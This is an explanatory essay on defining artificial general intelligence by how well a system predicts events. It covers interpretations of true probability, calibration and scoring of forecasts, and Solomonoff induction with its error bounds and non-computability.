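# Defining AGI by Predictive Knowledge: Knowing the True Distribution of Events Better Than Experts

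## Two ways to define AGI by how well it predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad abilities, unlike one that can only play chess or translate text. Most people who use the term also have a level of ability in mind, usually human level or higher. Beyond this they agree on little. Some define AGI by the jobs a machine could do, others by its mental abilities or by how fast it learns. A smaller group defines it by how well a system judges the probability of events, such as whether it will rain, which candidate will win, or whether a drug will work. On that view, a system is generally intelligent when its probabilities are good enough across all subjects, which can mean either that they are correct or that they are better than the experts' probabilities.

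### Where the term came from and why its meaning matters

IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' association, traces the goal of AGI to the field's founding proposals in the 1950s, before the term existed. Mark Gubrud gave an early definition in a 1997 paper on international security. As quoted in METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence.

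The name caught on a few years later among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. By then, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt colleagues who trained machines on single games had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the new term as a put-down of everyone else's work.

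The lack of an agreed meaning for AGI became hard to ignore in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) observes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

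Differing definitions are a serious problem for forecasts. "AGI by 2030" means a different event under each definition, so two people who expect the same machines in the same years can give arrival dates a decade apart. Safety rules have the same problem, because some government strategies and policies refer to AGI by name. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions at once. The choice of definition also affects which dangers people look for. METR defines AGI as AI that automates most non-physical work at expert level, and it traces the severe risks to an expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals, which a definition that mentions only probabilities leaves out.

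### Four families of definition

The best-known definitions are economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others are based on economic results rather than task performance, with thresholds such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

A second family of definitions compares machines with the human mind. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

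The third kind of definition is about learning. François Chollet, a researcher known for his puzzle tests of AI, defines AGI as a system that can acquire new skills at least as well as a human. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) prefers to define it as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Bennett thinks Chollet's idea descends from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

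The fourth family is predictive: a system is intelligent to the degree that it anticipates correctly what will happen.

Each of these choices involves a judgement about what is worth doing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that economic definitions treat unpaid or poorly paid work as less important, and that definitions that leave out physical tasks rank mental work above manual work. Somebody also has to decide which fields and questions a predictive definition covers, although it looks more neutral because events determine the right answers. A test on finance and geopolitics may rank systems differently from one on nursing and farming.

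### Events, distributions and information bases

An event here is anything that may or may not turn out to be true and that someone can check. "It rains in Bergen tomorrow" is an event once people agree on a weather station and a minimum amount of rain. Events don't have to be in the future. Whether a patient already has a disease is also an event if a test can settle it.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is. A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a question, and these probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster might give a 30% probability to a dry day in Bergen tomorrow, 50% to light rain and 20% to heavy rain. The probability of rain is then 50% plus 20%, or 70%.

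The forecaster's information base is the evidence available when giving the probability. Someone who has only the rainfall records for the month might give a 55% chance of rain, while someone with this evening's satellite images might give 70%. They can disagree without either making a mistake, because they have different evidence. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a forecasting problem as a question, a cutoff time, and an answer that becomes public only after the cutoff. The forecaster's evidence is whatever the web showed before the cutoff.

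Researchers also use "distribution" to mean the mix of tasks on which they test a system. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses this second sense to argue that generality always depends on the task distribution, and proves that arbitrarily small changes to the mix can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. That result concerns the choice of test and does not bear on whether a system's probabilities for rain or elections are right.

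### The absolute and the comparative definition

With these terms the two definitions take one sentence each.

- The absolute definition: AGI is a system that assigns the correct probability to every event.
- The comparative definition: AGI is a system whose probabilities are better than those of human experts in every field.

Neither has a canonical text. Both reconstruct, in a stricter form, a view that several authors hold more loosely.

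Let *p*(*E* | *I*) be the correct probability of an event *E* on the information base *I*, and let *s*(*E* | *I*) be the probability that the system gives. The absolute definition requires *s*(*E* | *I*) = *p*(*E* | *I*) for every *E*. Under the comparative definition, the system's error on a question is (*s* − *p*)², and the experts' error is computed in the same way. The system's average error must be smaller than the experts' in each field. It may do worse than the experts on many single questions, but better predictions in economics cannot make up for worse ones in medicine.

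A system can therefore meet the comparative definition without meeting the absolute one. The figures in the table below are invented. The experts and the system have the same evidence, and the result on each question is typical of its field.

| Field and question | Correct probability | Experts | System | Experts' error | System's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: will it rain in Bergen tomorrow? | 70% | 60% | 66% | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |
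| Politics: will the governing party win the next election? | 40% | 55% | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Medicine: will this drug succeed in its final trial? | 50% | 65% | 58% | 0.0225 | 0.0064 |

The system beats the experts three times out of three and is wrong three times out of three.

The same pattern appears in real data, with a statistical rule in place of the experts. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds, including cities in an old computer game. They replayed each city 1,000 times from the same starting point with different random numbers, and closely estimated each event's true probability from the share of replays in which it occurred. On 940 questions about rare events, 16 of the 24 models did better than a forecast that copied the frequencies from other cities. But every model overestimated the chances,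 with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%.

Conversely, a system with the correct probabilities will predict better on average than anyone with the same evidence, unless that person is also exactly right, in which case they tie. A fair comparison has to give both the same evidence, because a doctor who has examined the patient may well predict better than a machine that has drawn the correct conclusion from the written file alone.

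Both definitions set a high bar. Musser explains that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The comparative definition requires both, because an AGI must predict "better than experts" in "every field". No human meets it, since nobody predicts better than cardiologists, meteorologists and election analysts in all of their fields. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* illustrates how much stricter this is than common usage, because there a machine on a par with an average person could count as AGI.

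### Why define intelligence by prediction

The main argument is that every plan rests on expectations. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a student who expects the walk to school to take 30 minutes and leaves 30 minutes before class. After 20 minutes the student is only halfway there, revises the estimate, starts to run and arrives on time. A student with no expectation of where walking or running would lead would have no reason to choose one over the other. An agent that cannot predict the results of its actions in effect acts at random, and this applies to both the worker in the economic definitions and the learner in Chollet's. The other definitions may therefore depend on prediction, whether or not they mention it.

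Predictions can also be checked against what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this point in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into prediction and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes). Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may steer toward opposite results, so better steering doesn't lead to a single right answer. But two minds that start from the same information and keep getting better at prediction will move toward the same probabilities. If that is right, the absolute definition at least describes a single target, however distant.

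Finally, nobody can memorise the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Questions from ordinary benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect recall. *Foresight Arena* (2026) rules this out by using open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) chose live market questions for the same reason in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*.

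When a question is about the future, a model can't look up or remember the answer, but evaluators may have to wait weeks or months for the outcome. If they save time by reusing old questions, a model with access to the live web can look up what happened, so the test measures retrieval instead of forecasting. Lee and colleagues warn that even without web access, the model may have learned the outcome in training, and that the cutoff dates developers report are too unreliable to rule this out. Simulated worlds avoid both problems because no text describes the future of a newly created world.

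The evidence that forecasting skill reflects general ability is fairly good. Across three simulations and nine kinds of task, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between models' forecasting scores and an index of general capability that draws on many public benchmarks. But in one of the simulations, a strategy game about rival civilisations, the correlation fell to 0.18 on questions of middling probability, and no model beat forecasts based simply on frequencies from other games. Forecasting scores seem to track general ability well when the questions cover a broad range, but may hardly track it at all when the range is narrow.

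### Who has held a view like this

The idea has roots in neuroscience as well as computer science. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that the brain's most important function is to predict its surroundings and reduce the error in those predictions, and some researchers have based a definition of intelligence on this view. Gamez (2025), in *P*, builds a measure of intelligence on the hypothesis that prediction is its most important component. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, accounting for the complexity of both the predictions and the environment. Gamez tested it on an agent in a virtual maze and on another that predicted series of data. The aim is to eventually rank humans, animals and machines on a single scale. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) had earlier defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to predict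 non-random sequences, graded by the length of the shortest program that can generate them.

These scales rank one system above another but don't set a point at which a system becomes an AGI. The two definitions above do set one, the first at perfect prediction and the second at the level of the experts.

The blog post *Foresight is not intelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk called the ability to predict the future the best measure of intelligence while promoting the forecasting results of Grok 4, a model from his company xAI. The post argues that prediction is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, because it leaves out agents who choose among alternatives in pursuit of goals.

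Chen makes the same objection with the example of two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is predictive ability, they are equally intelligent, even though only one stays dry. A weather model would count as intelligent too. The word "every" in the absolute and comparative definitions excludes the weather model, which doesn't predict elections or drug trials, but those definitions still don't distinguish between the two people. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

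Yudkowsky and Soares would count the umbrella as steering, and they doubt that a very good predictor could do without steering. Predicting the physical world well requires designing experiments, running them, and changing the plan if, halfway through, the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets.

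## What the true probability of an event is

Both definitions measure a system against a correct probability, such as the 70% chance of rain in Bergen, but it is hard to say what makes that number correct. The statistician David Spiegelhalter points out in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* that a temperature forecast has a true value that anyone can measure, while a forecast of a 70% chance of rain does not, because it either rains or it doesn't and there is no "probability-ometer". *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the ideal forecast as one that equals the true distribution behind the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can directly measure how close a forecast comes to it.

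The correct number could be the frequency of similar events, a physical chance, or the degree to which a body of evidence supports the event. Four cases bring out the differences:

- a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand;
- an election after the polls have closed, as seen by one person with no information, one with a poll and one with the final count;
- a radium atom that may decay within the next 1,600 years, to which physics gives a probability of about 1/2;
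- a digit of pi so far along that nobody has computed it.

### Long-run frequency

On the simplest view, a coin's probability of heads is the share of its tosses that land heads. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Alan Hájek's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this finite frequentism and defines the probability of an attribute in a reference class (a group of similar cases) as the proportion of the class that has it. On this view, knowing the true distribution would mean knowing an enormous table of statistics.

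This works well for the atom, since about half of any large sample of radium decays in 1,600 years. It also works for the covered coin. About half of all such tosses land heads, and it doesn't matter that this one has already landed. For pi, one can count how often each digit appears among those computed so far. If all ten digits occur equally often, each has a probability of 1/10.

Defining an event's probability as its observed frequency is a problem for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once and then melted down has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. The same problem applies to the 2020 US presidential election, which also happened only once. Longer runs don't fully solve the problem, because any coin tossed an odd number of times would count as biased, and a fair coin tossed a million times has less than one chance in a thousand of landing heads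 exactly half the time.

Some frequentists therefore define probability by an imaginary endless run of trials. But nobody sees such a run, and its frequency can depend on the order of the results. For example, the proportion of even numbers settles at a half if we list the whole numbers in their usual order, but at a quarter if we list them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on. Richard von Mises, who worked out a strict version of the theory, accepted that it gives no probabilities for single cases. He wrote that the "probability of death" of one particular person had "no meaning at all for us". If he was right, neither definition of AGI can apply to a particular election or patient.

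### The reference class problem

Even with plenty of data, someone has to choose which cases count as similar. Hájek gives the example of his own probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and each class has its own survival rate. In medicine, the choice can have serious consequences. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, suggests that they classed her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate for that class. Doctors who grouped patients by different features could have given her a different number.

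Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because a class defined by everything about a patient contains only that patient, so the frequency within it is again 0 or 1.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main rival interpretations of probability face some version of the problem, not just frequentism. The right class for a person's lifespan seems to be the one that reflects all the relevant evidence, but Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which evidence is relevant until one already has some probabilities. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly concludes that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief must still decide which considerations to base it on.

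*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem across a large set of predictions, although they can't solve it for one individual. An AGI that forecasts millions of events could then have an excellent record even if nobody could show that 87% was the right figure for Jolie.

### Objective chance and the Principal Principle

Many people feel that a radium atom has its own probability of decaying, whatever other atoms do and whatever anyone believes. The philosopher David Lewis calls this probability chance, and calls a person's degree of belief credence. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, argues that our best grip on chance comes from how it should guide credence. He expresses the link in a rule, the Principal Principle:

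*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

Here *A* is an event, such as a coin landing heads at noon, and *X* is the statement that its chance at a given time is *x*. *C* is any reasonable set of credences held before seeing evidence, and *E* is any "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that affects one's credence in *A* only through *A*'s chance. So anyone who knows the chance of an event and has no direct news of the outcome should have a credence in it equal to that chance.

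Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, and then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That record might make you doubt that the coin is fair, but it is admissible, so if you remain sure of the chance, your credence in heads should stay at 50%. If a reliable witness tells you after noon that the coin landed heads, your credence should rise to nearly 100%, because the report is inadmissible and the principle no longer requires your credence to match the chance. If you aren't sure of the chance, you average the possible chances, weighting each by your credence in it. In Lewis's example, you have 27% credence that the chance is 50%, 22% that it is 35% and 51% that it is 80%, so your credence in heads is 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80%, or 62%.

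Chances also change over time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork may start with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. That chance may fall to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, then rise to 78% by 11:45. Lewis shows that the chance at any moment equals the credence a reasonable person would have after learning the complete history of the world up to then and all the laws that connect history to chances. Knowing the true distribution would therefore mean knowing both that history and those laws.

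This gives the atom a definite number, but the results are odd in the other cases. Lewis writes that "what's past is no longer chancy", so the covered coin's chance of heads is already 0 or 1, although someone who hasn't looked is right to be 50% confident of heads. The same is true of the election once the votes are in the boxes, and of whether a patient already has a disease. The digit of pi could never have been different, so the chance that it is a 7 has always been 0 or 1. If the absolute definition is about chances, an AGI must know every past fact and every digit of pi.

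Diagnosis is a further problem for the view that chance is a physical tendency to bring something about. A doctor wants to know how probable an illness is, given a positive test. A sick patient may have a physical tendency to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive test has a physical tendency to have come from a sick patient.

### Laplace's demon

Some people doubt that any event, even a future one, has a chance between 0 and 1. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, translated from an early nineteenth-century work, Laplace (1902) imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing, and can analyse it all. For this intelligence, later known as Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". If the world is deterministic, meaning that its present state and laws fix everything that follows, the demon gives every event a probability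 of 0 or 1.

Only a probability of 0 or 1 would then be the full truth about an event, and every forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain would be wrong. Hájek calls the function that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood the "ultimate expert", but he doesn't accept it as an interpretation of probability, because a probability must be able to take values in between. An absolute definition that used this function as its standard would require an AGI to know everything.

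The atom may be an exception. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, its decay is uncertain even to someone with complete knowledge of the present. In David Bohm's deterministic version of the theory, however, the uncertainty comes from ignorance of the starting conditions. Spiegelhalter thinks quantum chance has a negligible influence on everyday life, while Lewis considers a coin toss genuinely chancy, because air resistance depends partly on chance interactions between the coin and air molecules.

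Laplace still thought forecasters should use probabilities between 0 and 1. He held that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge, and illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C, one containing only black balls and two containing only white. People who know different things about the urns can correctly give different probabilities that a ball drawn from C is black. Someone who knows nothing more gives 1/3, someone who knows that A contains only white balls gives 1/2, and someone who knows that A and B both do is certain that the ball is black.

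### What the evidence supports

If probability depends on knowledge, the true probability of an event might be the one that a given body of evidence supports. Detectives seem to assume something like this when they ask how strongly the clues point to a suspect. The suspect is either guilty or not, but how strongly the clues point to guilt is a further question, and its answer doesn't depend on what any detective believes. The philosopher Timothy Williamson writes the evidential probability of a hypothesis *h* on evidence *e* as *P*(*h* | *e*), where *P* measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. Knowing the true distribution would mean giving each hypothesis exactly the probability that the evidence supports, however little evidence there was.

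The weak point is *P*, since people can start from different views of what is plausible. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to turn evidential support into a branch of logic, ended up with a family of rules instead of one. Suppose that 10 draws from a bag with balls of three colours have produced 6 red ones. Carnap's formula makes the probability that the next ball is red

(6 + *λ*/3) / (10 + *λ*)

where *λ* measures how strongly the reasoner clings to equal odds for the three colours. With *λ* = 3 the answer is 54%, and with *λ* = 30 it is 40%. Logic doesn't settle which *λ* to use. But after 1,000 draws with 600 red, the same two settings give 59.9% and 59.2%. Evidence of this kind can narrow the range of reasonable answers a great deal, but a question with few precedents may leave it wide.

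Assigning equal odds can give different probabilities for the same event, depending on which quantity the odds apply to. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is under six inches is 1/2. But if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8, because a cube with six-inch sides has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot.

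Pi raises a different difficulty because the rules for computing it settle every digit. A perfect reasoner who knows those rules can therefore be certain of any digit. The statistician Harold Jeffreys took this view of the 10,000th digit of e, which nobody knew when he wrote. He denied that the probability of its being a 5 was 0.1, because on the data of pure mathematics it was either certain or impossible. But a person without time to do the computation has good reason to say 1/10. That answer is correct only if the information base includes a limit on computation as well as a list of facts.

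| Event | Frequency | Chance | Support from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The covered coin shows heads | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 for anyone who hasn't looked |
| The governing party has won the election | Depends on which elections count as similar | 0 or 1 | Different for each observer |
| The radium atom decays within 1,600 years | About 1/2 | About 1/2, if physics is not deterministic | About 1/2 for anyone who knows the physics |
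| The far digit of pi is a 7 | 1/10, if all digits are equally common | 0 or 1 | 1/10, or 0 or 1, depending on how much computation is allowed |

### Three election observers, all calibrated

Calibration cannot identify the true probability of an event, because forecasters who give different probabilities can all be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Imagine 100 elections, of which the governing party wins 50. It leads the poll in 50 and wins 40 of those, and it trails in the other 50 and wins 10. Three observers with different information can all be calibrated on these elections. One knows only that governing parties win half the time and gives the party a 50% chance in every election. Another sees the poll and gives 80% when the party leads and 20% when it trails. The third sees the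 final count and gives 100% when the party has won and 0% when it has lost.

| Observer | Probability given to the governing party | Number of elections | Governing party's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Poll | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Poll | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Final count | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Final count | 0% | 50 | 0 |

All three observers are perfectly calibrated, but in each of the ten elections where the governing party led the poll and lost, the first gave it a 50% chance of winning, the second 80% and the third 0%.

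*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) calls a forecast "ideal" relative to a set of information if it equals the distribution of the outcome given that information. In an example from *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), one forecaster knows the average around which a quantity will vary and another doesn't. The first gives a narrow distribution around that average, and the second gives a wide one around zero. Each forecast is ideal relative to what its forecaster knows, and any ideal forecast is calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that someone who hears a calibrated forecast and knows nothing else relevant should use it as it stands. Someone who hears the poll reader's forecast should therefore believe 80%, unless they also hear from the person with the count.

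### De Finetti's reply

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought the search for a true probability was a mistake. "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", he wrote in the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, and he compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reproduces the passage with comments in *Probability does not exist*. For de Finetti, a probability expresses one person's uncertainty, whether it concerns the future, a forgotten past or a sum that nobody has worked out. He would treat a stretch of pi's digits like a table of random numbers, and he considered determinism irrelevant.

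Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, stresses that de Finetti was rejecting only objective probability. People still have probabilities, and these must be consistent with each other. De Finetti measured them by the prices at which a person would buy or sell bets. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whether or not it rains, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents.

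Avoiding a guaranteed loss is a weak requirement. As Hájek observes, it permits opinions that most people would call crazy, as long as they are consistent with one another. Two people with the same satellite images could give rain 5% and 95% without either violating this requirement. The physicist E. T. Jaynes also regarded probability as a matter of knowledge, but he thought that two rational people with the same information should ideally arrive at the same number.

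De Finetti also explained why talking about true chances is so natural. Suppose that your probability for any series of heads and tails depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. He proved that your probabilities are then exactly those of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads. Spiegelhalter therefore concludes that it is often useful to act as if objective chances existed, even if they probably don't. A statistician's reply to Spiegelhalter, *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), agrees but argues that probability isn't special in this respect, since perfectly straight lines don't exist either, yet geometry is useful.

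If de Finetti is right, nothing in the world corresponds to *p*(*E* | *I*). The absolute definition then fails, because there is nothing for a system to match or miss. The comparative definition also fails if it measures each forecaster's distance from *p*. But forecasts can still be good or bad. If someone were 99.9% sure they could fly off a roof, to use Spiegelhalter's example, the outcome would show that they are a poor judge of probabilities.

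Höltgen shows that good forecasts can be useful even if there are no true probabilities behind them. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay each of 100 outdoor concerts $1,000 if it rains, and the forecast probabilities of rain add up to 30. If it rains at 30 of the concerts, the insurer pays exactly the $30,000 it expected. Only the total had to be right, not the probability for any one concert. If some policies pay more than others, the total has to be right for each size of policy, because otherwise the rain might fall mostly on the concerts with the largest payouts.

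### Two ways to repair the definitions

The absolute definition can still work if "the" correct probability is replaced by the probability that a stated set of information supports. An AGI would then be a system that gives this probability for any such set. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) suggests that the "true distribution" in statistical writing is perhaps best understood in a similar way, as the distribution given the largest available set of information. "Available" needs a precise limit, such as the satellite images and station records up to six this evening, because with the demon's information every answer might again be 0 or 1. The simulated cities that Lee and colleagues replayed 1,000 times have probabilities that are correct in this sense, for someone who knows the starting position but not the random numbers. Someone who knew both could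 work out what would happen.

The repaired version is fairly exact where evidence is plentiful, as with rain or radioactive decay, because reasonable people who start with different opinions end up with similar probabilities. For the first election under a new constitution, several quite different probabilities may be equally defensible, and we can require only that a system's answer fall within that range. A strict follower of de Finetti would reject even this requirement, because it assumes that evidence favours some opinions over others.

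The comparative definition needs a simpler change. Evaluators can compare the system's and the experts' forecasts with what actually happened, using a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, instead of measuring how far each is from an unknown *p*. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) traces this approach to the statistician Philip Dawid, whose prequential principle is to judge forecasters only by their forecasts and the outcomes. Both sides still need the same information, unless the test is meant to credit the experts for their private knowledge. Forecasts that change the events they predict need separate treatment. In the 100 elections, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.16 for the observer with the poll and 0.25 for the one with no information. Frequentists, believers in chance and followers of de Finetti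 can all accept that result without agreeing on the true probability of a single election.

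## The perfect predictor in theory and why no machine can be one

The absolute definition requires the correct probability of every event. In 1964 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a method whose probabilities approach the correct ones if some computer program generates the events, even with chance involved. Nobody has to know in advance which program it is. But no computer can carry out the method, and any predictor that a computer can run will fail on some sequence of events.

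### Solomonoff induction step by step

The method predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Bergen's weather record can be written this way, with 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one.

1. List every program for an idealised computer, called the reference machine, that can run any program at all.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight.
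3. Throw out the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Find the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. That share is the probability of a 1.

*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formulas. For data *x* and programs *p* of length |*p*|:

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−|*p*|) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

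*M*(1 | *x*) = *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*)

Suppose only two programs fit the data 010101. A 10-bit program alternates forever, while a 15-bit program alternates for six bits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is a 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one gets all the weight.

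The preference for short programs is a form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more trust. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. Both rules fit the data, so the only reason to prefer 10 is that its rule is simpler.

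For something as uncertain as the weather, programs that compute probabilities are easier to think about than programs that print fixed sequences. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that both versions lead to the same class of predictors. In the probabilistic version, the predictor multiplies each program's weight every day by the probability that program gave to what happened. Suppose one program gives rain a 50% chance every day, and another, five bits longer, gives it 70%. The 50% program starts with 32 times the weight. After 10 days, 7 of them rainy, its lead is down to about 14 to 1. After 100 days, 70 of them rainy, the 70% program leads by about 117 to 1.

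### How fast the errors shrink

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff gave the first estimate of the method's errors 14 years after his original papers. Let *μ* be the true distribution, here simply the one that generates the data, and let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The error at each step is the gap between the method's probability of a 1 and the true probability, given the same past. The expected total of the squared errors, over all time, is

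Σ E[(*M*(1 | past) − *μ*(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K* ≈ 0.347 *K*

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the bound in this form. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound twice as large because it sums the squared errors for both possible bits.

The proof starts from the fact that the true distribution *μ* is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of at least 2^(−*K*). The method therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that *μ* gives it. If a forecaster's penalty for each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came up, the method's total penalty can exceed that of *μ* by at most *K* bits, however long the sequence runs. Each error of size *e* adds at least 2.885*e*² bits to the method's expected penalty, so the squared errors can't add up to more than *K*/2.885, or about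 0.347*K*.

If *K* is 1,000, the total is at most about 347. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 34,700. The method therefore makes only finitely many errors this large, and after the last one, every error is 0.1 or less.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. At one forecast a day, 34,700 bad steps add up to 95 years, and the theorem doesn't limit when they occur. A program of 1,000 bits is also tiny, about as long as 125 characters of text, and a realistic model of the weather would need far more. If *K* were 8 million bits, or one megabyte, the same calculation would allow 277 million bad steps. These are upper limits, and the method may do much better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a tighter limit for cases where a program determines every bit without randomness. Someone who always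 bets on the likelier bit then makes at most about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of program length, or 1,400 for a program of 1,000 bits.

The theorem assumes that some program computes the true distribution. Legg and Hutter see no evidence against this for the physical universe, but the statistician Mark Schervish, quoted by Sterkenburg, doubted that nature has to be computable. Even if the assumption is false, a weaker guarantee holds. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that no computable predictor can beat Solomonoff's on any sequence by more than a constant factor.

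### Why no computer can run it

Some programs on the list compute for a long time and then print another bit, while others compute forever and print nothing. No general procedure can tell these apart, so nobody can finish adding up the weights.

A computer can approximate the sums by running more programs for longer, and each approximation rises toward its true value. But a prediction is one sum divided by another, and that ratio can rise or fall as the computation continues. Sterkenburg stresses that the approximations eventually approach the right probability, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given moment, and a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the computation at some point. If a computer can follow the rule for stopping, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and every such predictor does badly on some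 sequences.

### The diagonal argument

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence, one bit at a time, that it predicts badly. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of at least one half, the next bit is 0. Otherwise, the next bit is 1.

This works on a simple predictor that adds one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the bits so far, then uses the share of 1s as the probability that the next bit is 1. This rule is Carnap's formula for two outcomes with *λ* = 2.

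| Step | Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is 010101 and so on, which is easy to continue, but the formula never gives the right bit more than a 50% chance. A better predictor would predict the alternation, but the same rule would then produce a different sequence that it predicts badly.

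The proof covers every computable predictor. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and then write down the bit it rated less likely. The correct probability of a 1 is therefore always 0 or 1, and the predictor is off by at least one half at every step. Its total squared error grows by at least 1/4 per step, passing 347 within 1,400 steps and rising without limit. The total for Solomonoff's method would stay finite on the same sequence, so his method can't be computable.

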